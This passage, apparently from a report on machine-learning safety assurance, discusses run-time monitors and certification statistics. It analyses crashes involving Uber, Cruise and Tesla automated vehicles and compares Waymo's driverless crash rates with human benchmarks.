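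The right balance depends on what happens after an alarm. In *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025) designed a monitor for a simulated convoy of automated cars that read speed-limit signs. The monitor measures the statistical distance between each image and the training images, separately for red, green and blue. If the distance in any colour is so large that it would occur by chance at most 1% of the time, the car stops relying on the sign reader and switches to a simpler form of cruise control.

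If each of the three tests has a 1% false-alarm rate, between 1% and 3% of familiar signs should cause a false alarm, depending on how closely the colours agree. A car that passes 100 signs an hour would drop to the simpler mode one to three times an hour, which is probably only a nuisance. If a landing system ran the same test once per approach, it would abandon one to three of every 100 good approaches, and each would need another attempt or a pilot who could land without the system.

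### Declining to answer

A landing system that withholds its position estimate when a check fails is a selective predictor, a model that answers only when its answer seems reliable enough. The September 2026 study *Available Guardrails* investigated how much evidence it takes to certify that such a model meets a stated precision, the share of its answers that are right. Its data came from text requests to digital assistants, software tool calls, online comments, images of skin lesions and film ratings. Because none came from aviation, the results illustrate the statistics but don't estimate how well a landing system would perform.

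The certificate is based on the number of errors among the model's answers in a fresh sample. Suppose the designers want to certify at least 90% precision and the model's true precision is 95%. They then need 179 answers for an 80% chance of obtaining the certificate. If they want separate guarantees for 50 groups, such as 50 airports, they need 450 answers per group. If the true precision is only 91%, they need 13,407 per group, because it is hard to distinguish a model that barely meets the target from one that barely misses it. A safe model can therefore fail to get a certificate because its designers don't have enough data.

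To test changing conditions, the researchers raised the share of text requests outside the model's scope to 30%. This is a label shift, in which the proportions of the correct answers change but the inputs for each answer look the same as before. Precision fell to 75%. When the researchers knew the new proportions exactly and corrected for them, precision recovered to 93.5%, but the model answered only 45.5% of requests. When they had to estimate the proportions, precision was 86.7% and the model answered 68.7% of requests.

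Concept shift was worse, as seen earlier in the same study's recalibration figures. The researchers created it by making some of the model's confident, correct answers wrong without changing the inputs. If a landing aid declined to answer every time, as the recalibrated model did under the larger shift, the backup would have to handle every approach.

The delay in detecting such a shift may be the more serious problem, since the system keeps producing outputs in the meantime. The study's monitor was slow even though it checked labelled examples from 5% of the traffic, and aviation would need to detect much smaller changes. Suppose a landing system's rate of serious position errors doubles from 1 in 10,000 landings to 2 in 10,000. Even if someone checked every landing against an accurate reference, a monitor with a 5% risk of a false alarm would need about 100,000 landings to have roughly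 an 80% chance of detecting the change. EASA's demand that operators watch for worsening performance is reasonable, but for rare errors an operator might need years of records from a whole fleet to meet it.

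## Crashes involving Uber, Cruise and Tesla vehicles

If a landing aid rejects its own position estimate, the pilot can land the aircraft instead. Most cars that use learned models on public roads similarly rely on a human driver, but some have no driver.

### Levels, agencies and recalls

The standards body SAE sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2 the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road constantly and correct any mistakes. At Level 3 the driver may look away but must take over when an alert sounds. A Level 4 car needs no driver within its operational design domain, the conditions it is designed to handle, and a Level 5 car would need none anywhere. The levels describe who is responsible for the driving, not the quality of the software. Tesla's Autopilot and its more capable Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, are Level 2 systems,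 while Cruise's robotaxis had no driver. Uber was developing a car that could drive itself on mapped routes, but a paid operator had to supervise it during testing.

Two American agencies investigate crashes. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) determines the probable cause of an accident and makes recommendations, which it cannot enforce. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets safety standards for vehicles and can order a recall. Carmakers certify their own vehicles, as Outlook Business' *No Steering Wheel, No Mirrors* explains, so NHTSA usually acts only once a vehicle is on the road. Aviation regulators must approve a system before it is used, which is why PilotEye has waited so long.

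A defect investigation at NHTSA starts with a preliminary evaluation. If the evidence is strong enough, the agency upgrades it to an engineering analysis, which typically precedes a recall. In a recall, the manufacturer files a report describing the defect, the number of vehicles affected and the remedy, and then fixes the vehicles free of charge. For a software defect, the remedy is often an update, so the owner may not need to take the car to a garage.

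### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The road was dry and street lights lit it. The car, a modified Volvo, detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, first by radar and then by lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what happened next:

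| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification of the pedestrian | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
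| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The changing labels did so much damage because the software discarded its record of the pedestrian's earlier positions after each change, and without them it could not work out which way she was moving. Whenever a label lasted long enough to build up a new record, the software assumed that she would follow the lane, as vehicles and bicycles there normally do, but she was walking across the road the whole time. Predicting her path didn't require knowing what she was, because an object that has moved two metres to the right in the last second and a half will probably keep moving to the right.

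The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian, but the correct label would have helped less than one might expect. The NTSB found that the design made no allowance for jaywalkers. The software did not assign a goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, although it could predict from their speed that they would cross if it classified them as pedestrians continuously.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 0.71 g or a very rapid increase in braking. The software then held off braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake hard for no reason. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert her when the delay began. After that second, braking within the permitted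 limits could no longer prevent the collision, and Uber had not designed the car to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. An alarm sounded, the software began a plan to slow down gradually, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

Removing the delay, which is probably the most shocking detail, would not have prevented the crash. The recorded speeds put the car about 22 metres from her when the delay began. Braking from that instant at 0.71 g, the maximum Uber allowed, would have reduced the impact speed to about 18 mph. But Uber had also limited how quickly braking could build up, and under that limit the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph. At 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres away and needed about 42 metres to stop within both limits. A correct prediction then could have prevented the crash without emergency braking.

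Uber and Volvo each estimated what other software would have done. Fortune (2019) reports Uber's claim that its revised system would have recognised the woman and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. Volvo simulated its automatic emergency braking, which avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. This system was off at the time of the crash because its radar could interfere with Uber's and because the brakes could not prioritise commands from two systems. Volvo assumed that its sensors would work ideally, so the true result might have been worse.

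The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. Over the whole trip, she looked towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone, for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak safety culture as a contributing factor. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

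That order of blame seems too generous to Uber. Less than five months earlier, the company had gone from two operators per car to one. It rarely checked the video it recorded of its operators, and it relied on this one person to act during a delay that she didn't know had started. She had completed the same loop 73 times with the car driving itself, and that kind of repetition teaches people to expect nothing to happen.

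The unstable labels probably came from a learned model, since such models typically classify objects from sensor data and a person pushing a bicycle looks a bit like two of the categories. But engineers chose the rules that discarded her past positions, did not account for jaywalkers and delayed the braking, and a reviewer could have read and questioned those rules. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes and to brake hard even when that can only make a collision less severe. It also put a second operator back in the car.

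More driving on the same route was unlikely to reveal these faults. Uber's cars had already driven it about 50,000 times, or 560,000 miles if each trip covered the full 11.2-mile loop. A simple simulation could have revealed them by moving an object steadily across the road, switching its label every half second, and checking whether the predicted path stayed the same. A dummy pushing a bicycle across a test track at night would also have tested the sensors and the braking. A supervisor who watched a few minutes of video from this trip would have seen the problem with the operators.

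### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

Cruise was General Motors' robotaxi company, and its cars carried passengers in San Francisco with nobody at the wheel. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in the next lane hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car moved right and braked hard but still hit her. It stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her along.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) traces the second movement to the collision detection subsystem, software that determined whether the car should stay where it was or pull out of traffic after a crash, based on who else was involved, where the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. In this case, the software classified a frontal collision as a side collision. Pulling over is reasonable after another car has scraped the door, because it clears the lane, but it is about the worst thing to do after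 a frontal collision with a person, who may be under the car.

Cruise wrote that the error could recur after a collision with "a pedestrian positioned low on the ground in the path". This is probably because sensors higher up on the car can't easily detect a person lying against the front bumper, so the software has to infer the point of impact from incomplete data. Few crashes in any training or test set would look like this one, because another driver's collision had put the pedestrian in the car's path.

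The misclassification was a perception error, whether or not Cruise used a learned model for that step. It led to further injury because the next rule acted on the classification without any check that the space under and around the car was clear. The rule could instead have kept the car still after any contact with a person until somebody had looked. A stationary car can block an ambulance or get hit from behind, but these risks are small compared with dragging someone. A driver in the car would have known that a pedestrian had just disappeared in front of the bonnet. With no driver, the safeguard was an automatic fallback manoeuvre, which in this case caused the further injury. The chance of the backup failing is the term b in the accident formula for run-time monitors.

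Cruise estimated that this fault could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Human drivers have about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, according to the figures Kalra and Paddock used, so one to ten more such collisions over that distance would have been hard to spot in the fleet's overall record. By the 3/n rule, Cruise would need 30 million miles without such a collision to rule out even the higher rate with 95% confidence.

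After the crash, Cruise found the fault in about three weeks by searching its past driving data and simulating similar collisions. The same kind of simulation before launch, with a person placed at many points around and beneath the car after an impact, would probably have exposed the fault. Most testing of automated cars concerns how to avoid a collision, and testers can easily neglect what the car does in the ten seconds after one.

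California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, and Cruise then stopped driverless operations across the country (Insurance Journal, 2023). In November the company recalled the software on 950 vehicles, all owned by Cruise and GM. Cruise said the updated software would have kept the car stationary on October 2. The repair took a month. NHTSA had meanwhile been investigating how Cruise cars behaved around pedestrians more generally, after two crash reports and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business at the end of the following year.

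### Autopilot and the attentive driver

Uber assigned one employee to supervise each test car, and the operator in its crash had three weeks of training. Tesla relies on its customers to supervise their cars. NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in 2021 because Teslas were running into parked emergency vehicles, and it came to believe that the system did too little to keep drivers engaged. In response, Tesla recalled about 2.03 million cars in December 2023, updating their software with stronger warnings and checks. The agency closed its investigation in April 2024, according to TechCrunch's *Tesla’s ‘Full Self-Driving’ software under investigation for traffic safety violations*.

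Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* describes the underlying problem, automation complacency. This is the same over-reliance that could stop pilots with PilotEye from looking out, and it can cancel out improvements in the software. Suppose a system makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and the driver catches 99% of them, so the car crashes every 100,000 miles. An update then makes the mistakes ten times rarer. If the driver, who now goes weeks without having to intervene, catches only 80% of them, the car crashes every 50,000 miles, twice as often as before.

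These figures are invented, and the effect may not always be so strong. But they show why testing the software alone is not enough for a Level 2 system. A better test would have ordinary owners who have used the system for several months drive on a closed track with a stationary police car in their lane, and record how many brake in time. Testing people on their first day would probably make the system look safer than it is.

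In October 2026 a Tesla drove through cones and flares on a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD on. Digital Trends cautions that investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active, though the car's data logs may show whether it was. If the driver's account is correct, the software failed to respond to a marked road closure, and the driver monitoring failed to stop him from using FSD while asleep.

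### Full Self-Driving in glare and at red lights

Tesla's FSD relies on cameras to follow a route on city streets and motorways. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. NHTSA (2026) upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis in March 2026, when it had counted nine crashes, one of them fatal. The analysis covers about 3.2 million cars, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

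NHTSA's investigation of Tesla FSD concerns what Tesla calls degradation detection, a run-time monitor that should warn the driver in time when visibility is too poor for the cameras. The monitor uses the same cameras as the driving software, so glare can impair both at once. Tesla has updated the monitor, but CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes* reports that the update might have prevented only three of the nine crashes.

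A separate sensor such as radar would make the two less likely to fail at the same time. Tesla announced in May 2021 that it was removing the forward radar from two of its models. NHTSA asked Tesla for more information in a letter dated July 2, 2026, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). According to a Chinese summary of Electrek's reporting, 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), NHTSA used the letter to request all the material behind an internal Tesla document whose title translates roughly as "radar saves us". The summary also says that NHTSA is examining a 2024 change that turned the degradation alert from red to yellow and removed its sound. If that is accurate, Tesla made the warning easier to miss when the driver is most needed. Tesla had until August 12 to reply, and NHTSA does not appear to have announced a recall since.

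Engineers could test such a monitor without waiting for bad weather. They would take recordings of a car approaching a stationary vehicle, add glare or fog in small steps, and note how far away the car is when the software first detects the vehicle and when the driver gets a warning. At 60 mph, a driver who needs three seconds to take over covers about 80 metres before braking. Any conditions in which both the detection and the warning come too late count as a failure. Simulated glare may differ from real glare, so some of the runs would have to take place on a track at sunset.

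The second inquiry, opened in October 2025, concerns cars that ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road with FSD on. NHTSA listed 58 incidents, including 14 crashes with 23 injuries, among about 2.9 million cars. In six of the crashes, the car approached a red light and continued into the junction, according to Insurance Journal (2025). The article also quotes a Houston driver's complaint that FSD was not recognising traffic signals. The latest public step appears to be NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), sent that December, so this inquiry is at an earlier stage than the one on visibility.

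The agency wants to know whether FSD detects signals correctly and whether it responds to them correctly. Investigators could separate these questions for Uber's software because its logs recorded each label and prediction. Tesla has described recent versions of FSD as a single network that turns camera images into steering and braking commands. If so, there may be no line of code for "stop at red" to inspect, and a car that runs a red light might have misread the light or learned from drivers who roll through.

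Replaying a junction many times and changing only the colour of the light can help distinguish these explanations. If the car's behaviour doesn't change, the colour is not reaching the part of the system that decides how to drive. If the car slows for red but then goes anyway, the fault is more likely in how it responds to the colour. Failures may also depend on rarer features, such as a second set of lights for the next junction along, so the replays need to cover many layouts. The 58 incidents don't help much in estimating how often the fault occurs, because nobody outside Tesla knows how many red lights the cars met or how many times a driver braked and didn't report it.

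### The Cybercab and Tesla's figures

Tesla also runs robotaxis without a driver. The first were ordinary Model Ys. On September 3, 2026, Tesla began charging for rides in Austin in the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. The same day, NHTSA opened an inquiry, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), into how Tesla had certified that about 1,000 Cybercabs meet federal safety standards.

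This dispute is mainly about hardware rules, so its outcome will be little evidence of how well the software drives. One standard, for example, requires foot-operated brakes. A company can apply for an exemption that allows up to 2,500 non-compliant vehicles a year. Amazon's Zoox has one, but Tesla certified the Cybercab itself instead. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety told Reuters that he saw no reasonable interpretation under which the car could comply. Tesla answered NHTSA's questions by the October 30 deadline and asked the agency to keep the whole response confidential, according to UA.News' *Tesla seeks confidentiality for NHTSA Cybercab safety response*. At that point, NHTSA had not said that the Cybercab breaks any standard.

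In October 2026, NHTSA took up a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in school zones. AutoSpies' *NHTSA Opens Probe For Tesla Robotaxis Speeding And Ignoring School Zones* reports that the evidence so far consists of one complaint to the agency, three social media reports and some videos, and that NHTSA has not yet decided whether to open a full investigation.

Tesla's main evidence that its robotaxis are safe is a report of October 21, 2026, in which it claimed no injuries in more than 3.11 million driverless miles since January. By the 3/n rule, this shows with 95% confidence that the injury rate is no higher than about 96 per 100 million miles. The record is encouraging, but Tesla would need 3.9 million miles without an injury to show that the cars are as safe as human drivers, and it could reach that total fairly soon.

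Which miles are counted matters more. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*, an article written with AI and then edited, notes that the total excludes miles driven with a safety monitor on board and miles driven in Cybercab test cars that have a steering wheel. Two people were hurt in crashes of those test cars in September. The driverless cars keep to slow streets and car parks. In the 43 robotaxi crashes in NHTSA's file, the median speed just before the crash was 1 mph, and none happened on a highway. Their record is therefore evidence about slow streets in a few cities and should be compared with that of human drivers on the same streets.

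Tesla has for years published the number of miles its customers' cars travel between crashes with driver assistance on, and compared it with the American average. Road type alone can distort that comparison. Suppose people crash once every 4 million miles on motorways and once every million miles in cities, and the software is exactly as safe as they are on each. If 90% of the software's miles are on motorways, it crashes about once every 3.1 million miles. If only 30% of people's miles are on motorways, they crash about once every 1.3 million miles, which makes the software look more than twice as safe as they are.

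The drivers and cars also differ. Teslas are newer than the average American car and have automatic emergency braking whether Autopilot is on or off, and their owners may be older or richer than other drivers. People also tend to switch the system off when the road gets difficult, so the hardest miles are counted as manual driving. In every supervised mile, the driver may have prevented a crash. If drivers catch 99 out of 100 dangerous mistakes, the software would crash 100 times as often without them, so a low crash rate under supervision is poor evidence that the software can drive safely alone. A fair comparison would match roads, times of day and kinds of crash, and use only miles without a driver. Researchers have tried to do roughly this with Waymo's robotaxis.

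## Waymo's crash record compared with human drivers

Most operators of driverless cars publish little or nothing about how far their cars drive, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. Waymo is the main exception. By the end of June 2026 its cars had covered 271.3 million rider-only miles, meaning miles with no human driver in the car. About 92 million of these were in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta.

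On its safety hub, a web page with data that anyone can download, Waymo compares these cars with a human benchmark, the crash rate of human drivers on comparable roads:

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Crashes expected at the human rate | Waymo's crashes | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79–85%) |
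| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 437 | 80 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 58 | 3 | 95% (85–99%) |

The hub gives the rates, the reductions and the number of crashes avoided, and the other counts are calculated from these. The intervals reflect only random variation in Waymo's own crash counts. A crash appears in every row it qualifies for, whoever caused it.

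### How Waymo makes the comparison

1. **Waymo's crashes.** Operators must report crashes to NHTSA under a federal order, and the hub uses these reports. It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo and those in which the Waymo was legally parked, because police databases would not count such a vehicle either.
2. **Outcomes.** The federal reports say whether anyone claimed an injury and whether an airbag inflated. For serious injuries, Waymo requests the police report and counts the crash if the police recorded an incapacitating injury or a death.
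3. **Human crashes and miles.** These come from state crash records and traffic estimates for the same counties. Waymo keeps only passenger vehicles on the types of road its cars use, which excludes freeways.
4. **Vehicles instead of crashes.** When two human drivers collide, that is one crash but two crashed vehicles, and the traffic estimates include both drivers' miles. Americans had 1.9 crashes per million miles in 2022 but 3.3 crashed vehicles. A robotaxi fleet's record counts crashed vehicles, so comparing it with the lower figure would make a fleet that is exactly as safe as people look about 75% worse.
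5. **Location.** Waymo weights the human crash rate in each small area by the share of its own miles driven there.
6. **Unreported crashes.** NHTSA estimates that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to include them. It makes no such correction for airbags or serious injuries.

Waymo added the location step in March 2025 (Waymo, 2025), which can change the benchmark a lot. If people crash six times per million miles downtown and twice per million miles in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown and the rest in the suburbs, they average 2.8 crashes per million miles. For a robotaxi fleet that does 70% of its driving downtown, the fair benchmark is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.8 crashes per million miles.

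The correction for unreported crashes matters less. Without it, the injury benchmark would be about 2.6 per million miles, and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%.

Waymo doesn't adjust its comparison for time of day because it lacks data on when people drive. This probably makes its cars look worse, since crash rates are higher late at night and, according to Autonomous Vehicle International, the share of driving done overnight is about four times as high for Waymo's cars as for the average person.

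### A second benchmark from the insurers' institute

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison in the preprint *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). To account for human drivers' unreported crashes, the researchers read the reports of 736 crashes involving highly automated cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police, rather than adding estimated crashes to the human total. They answered yes or maybe for 22%.

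Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. Their rate of 1.28 per million miles was 68% (60–75%) lower than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. Teoh and colleagues didn't weight the human rate by where Waymo drives, but weighting the four cities by Waymo's miles makes almost no difference, giving a reduction of 67%.

The results vary more by city. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, the rate was 3% higher than the human rate, though that figure is based on two crashes.

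San Francisco is also where the two benchmarks disagree. With the correction for unreported crashes removed, the hub's injury crash rates for human drivers match those of Teoh and colleagues in Phoenix (1.3 per million miles) and Los Angeles (1.7). In San Francisco, the hub's rate is 4.6 and theirs is 1.3. The most likely reason is that their San Francisco data include Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo drove mainly in the dense city itself, a mismatch they acknowledge. The hub's figure is probably more accurate, but San Francisco accounts for over half of the injury crashes in its benchmark, so an error there would matter more than an error in any other city.

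If the lower San Francisco rate were right, human drivers would have had about 620 injury crashes over Waymo's miles instead of 1,024. Waymo had 183, which would still be 71% fewer.

### Three serious crashes where people would have had 58

The figure for serious injuries attracts the most attention and depends on the fewest crashes. Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles*, reports that through March 2026 Waymo had 94% fewer crashes with serious injury or worse than expected of human drivers, a difference of 45 crashes. If 45 is 94% of the expected number, human drivers would have had about 48 such crashes and Waymo had three.

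If crashes happen independently at a steady average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. If the true average were 0.6 over that distance, three or more crashes would happen 2.5% of the time. If it were 8.8, three or fewer would happen 2.5% of the time. The 95% interval for the average, given a count of three, is therefore 0.6 to 8.8. That is 1.3% to 18% of the human number of 48, a reduction of roughly 82% to 99%.

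Waymo's own hub lists 47 fewer crashes for the same period instead of 45, which hardly changes the interval. The June figures are 55 fewer crashes and a 94.8% reduction, which imply 58 expected crashes and narrow the interval to 85–99%.

These intervals don't include the uncertainty in the benchmark. If the true human figure were 29 crashes, half the benchmark, the reduction would be 90%, with an interval of 70–98%. The data would be compatible with no improvement only if the benchmark were more than six times too high.

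The count of three may also leave out some recent crashes, because Waymo marks a crash's severity as "unknown" when it can't get a police report in time. At 170 million miles, Waymo reported a 92% reduction, which also implies about three crashes. The count then didn't rise over the next 100 million miles, in which human drivers would have had about 21 crashes. That may be a real achievement, but if ten crashes were missing, the reduction would be about 78%.

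### Too few miles to judge deaths

Teoh and colleagues found no deaths in the federal reports on highly automated cars from July 2021 to December 2024. At least two fatal crashes involving driverless Waymos happened in 2025. In January, a speeding car hit a line of vehicles waiting at a traffic light in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another vehicle died. In September, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo, and another vehicle then hit the motorcyclist and drove away. According to public accounts, other road users were at fault in both crashes. By the hub's definition, both belong among its three crashes with serious injury or worse.

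At the national rate of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, 271 million miles would produce about three deaths. But that rate counts people killed on all roads, including rural highways. On ordinary streets in the four urban areas that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers are involved in about 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles. This is a closer match, and at that rate Waymo's cars would have been in about six fatal crashes.

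The Poisson interval for two crashes is 0.24 to 7.2, or between 96% fewer and 20% more than six, so the record isn't yet enough to show that the cars reduce deaths. The total mileage is close to the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but their figure applies only to a test with no deaths.

Others caused the two crashes, but removing them for that reason would be wrong unless the benchmark also left out every fatal crash that a human driver was in but didn't cause. If Waymo's cars had one more fatal crash by about 410 million miles, the interval would barely exclude the human rate. At their spring 2026 pace, they would reach that mileage in early 2027.

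Waymo agrees that it hasn't driven enough to measure its death rate separately. Instead, it cites simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The simulations are useful evidence about known kinds of crash in one suburb, but they can't reveal new kinds that only a driverless car would cause. For example, a Cruise car that had stopped after hitting a pedestrian moved again with the pedestrian underneath.

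### Which crashes the cars avoid

The hub divides injury crashes by type:

| Type of crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo's crashes | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% (94–98%) |
| One vehicle into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% (36–58%) |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% (84–97%) |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% (90–99.7%) |
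| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% (69–91%) |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% (74–94%) |
| Following an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | 59% (37–73%) |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% (63–92%) |

Nearly half of the 841 injury crashes that the cars avoided would have happened at intersections. This is plausible, since a car that doesn't run red lights or misjudge a gap while turning should crash less often there.

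*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed study by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo, covered 56.7 million miles through January 2025. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark (interval 87–99%) and 91% fewer crashes in which an airbag inflated (76–98%). They also had significantly fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and significantly fewer single-vehicle and secondary crashes. Waymo was not significantly worse in any of the eleven crash types studied. Data from four times as many miles have since narrowed the interval without changing the estimate.

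Waymo's smallest improvement over human drivers is in rear-end crashes, which now make up nearly half of its injury crashes. Usually the other car runs into the Waymo. In the two-vehicle rear-end crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied, the Waymo was in front in 13 and behind in two. Waymos hit the car ahead at a rate 91% below that of human drivers.

Teoh and colleagues found that Waymos were hit from behind 40% less often than human drivers, though with only 13 crashes the interval runs from 65% less to 3% more. So there is no sign that Waymos make these crashes more common by braking abruptly, which is one worry about robotaxis, but a human driver might still have avoided some of them by braking more gently.

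*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), an independent preprint, compares the mix of crashes instead of their rate, so it doesn't need mileage and can include operators other than Waymo. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers (0.23 to 0.46 times as large), as did single-vehicle crashes (0.19 to 0.56 times). In rear-end crashes serious enough to compare, the driverless car was in front about eight times as often as it was behind, while human drivers are in front and behind equally often.

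Jang's method can't show whether driverless cars crash more or less overall. It also relied on a language model to classify crashes from written descriptions, and the model was right in only 74% of the cases Jang could check. The result for single-vehicle crashes holds after correcting for these errors. The result for turning crashes is less certain because the federal data contain no separate record of that type.

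### Insurance claims

The reinsurance company Swiss Re worked with Waymo on a comparison that used liability claims, in which somebody seeks payment for damage or injury, instead of police reports. An early study of 3.8 million miles found that Waymo had 76% fewer property damage claims than human drivers from the same areas, and no injury claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that a larger follow-up, covering 25.3 million miles, found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims.

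Liability claims depend on who was responsible, while the hub counts every crash. The two kinds of evidence also have different weaknesses. For example, drivers who settle a minor crash without calling the police may still make a claim, so missing police reports can't explain the result.

The follow-up also compared Waymo with people driving recent models, which have better safety equipment. The reductions were nearly as large, at 86% and 90%, so newer equipment can't explain much of the difference, which was one of the problems with Tesla's figures. Waymo helped to produce the study, so it isn't fully independent, and it covers 25 million miles, less than a tenth of what the cars have now driven.

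### Objections and replies

Quartz reports that critics want more evaluations that don't depend on Waymo. The company replies that its methods have passed peer review, that anyone can repeat the calculations and that NHTSA can investigate missing reports. Still, every study of Waymo's crash rate, including the one from IIHS, relies on mileage figures from the company. Overstated mileage is unlikely to explain the whole result, because Waymo would have had to exaggerate it more than fivefold to hide an injury rate as high as the human benchmark.

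The crash descriptions are a more realistic concern, because the operators write them. Jang found 26 crashes in which the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle. Given only the descriptions, the language model identified seven of them. Teoh and colleagues also relied on these descriptions, though three people judged each crash. Their work is independent of Waymo's analysis but uses its data, and two of them had earlier written guidelines for such studies with Waymo researchers. The hub's counts of injuries and airbag deployments leave less room for interpretation.

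Another problem is that nearly half of the Waymos in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted were empty, so fewer people could get hurt. Jang estimates that the empty cars explain about 42% of the gap between driverless and human-driven cars in the share of crashes that injure someone. Waymo replies convincingly that airbags inflate whether or not the car has passengers, and that crashes with an inflated airbag are also down by 82% compared with human drivers.

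Quartz also mentions that the cars keep to mapped urban roads. The benchmark partly accounts for this by using the same counties and types of road, but it doesn't show how the cars would do elsewhere. None of the five cities gets much snow, so a move to a snowy city would be a covariate shift that the record doesn't cover. The comparison also leaves out freeways. Within a city, the cars may drive on slower streets more than people do. In the IIHS study, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened where the limit was 25 mph or less, compared with about 8% of human drivers' crashes, though the limit was unknown for almost a quarter of the human drivers' crashes.

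Streetsblog USA (2026) considers the average human driver too low a standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, speeding or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues accept that being safer than people doesn't make a car "safe", but consider both comparisons legitimate. Waymo replies that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive drivers cover, so their crash rate can't be calculated. It does compare its software with a model of such a driver in simulations. The objection matters less for serious injuries, because the reduction is so large. Even if attentive drivers had half as many serious-injury crashes as the average driver, Waymo's three would still be 90% fewer.

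The hub also pools data from every version of the software, a weakness described earlier for test records. Waymo replies that most of the miles are recent and that splitting the data by version would leave too few crashes to analyse. Waymo relies on a separate safety case to approve each release.

Three months of driving is enough to detect a very dangerous software release, but not a smaller decline in safety. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles between April and June 2026. Over that distance, a release as dangerous as the average human driver would have had about 11 serious crashes, which Waymo would notice. A release twice as dangerous as its predecessors would have had about one instead of the expected 0.5, a difference too small to detect.

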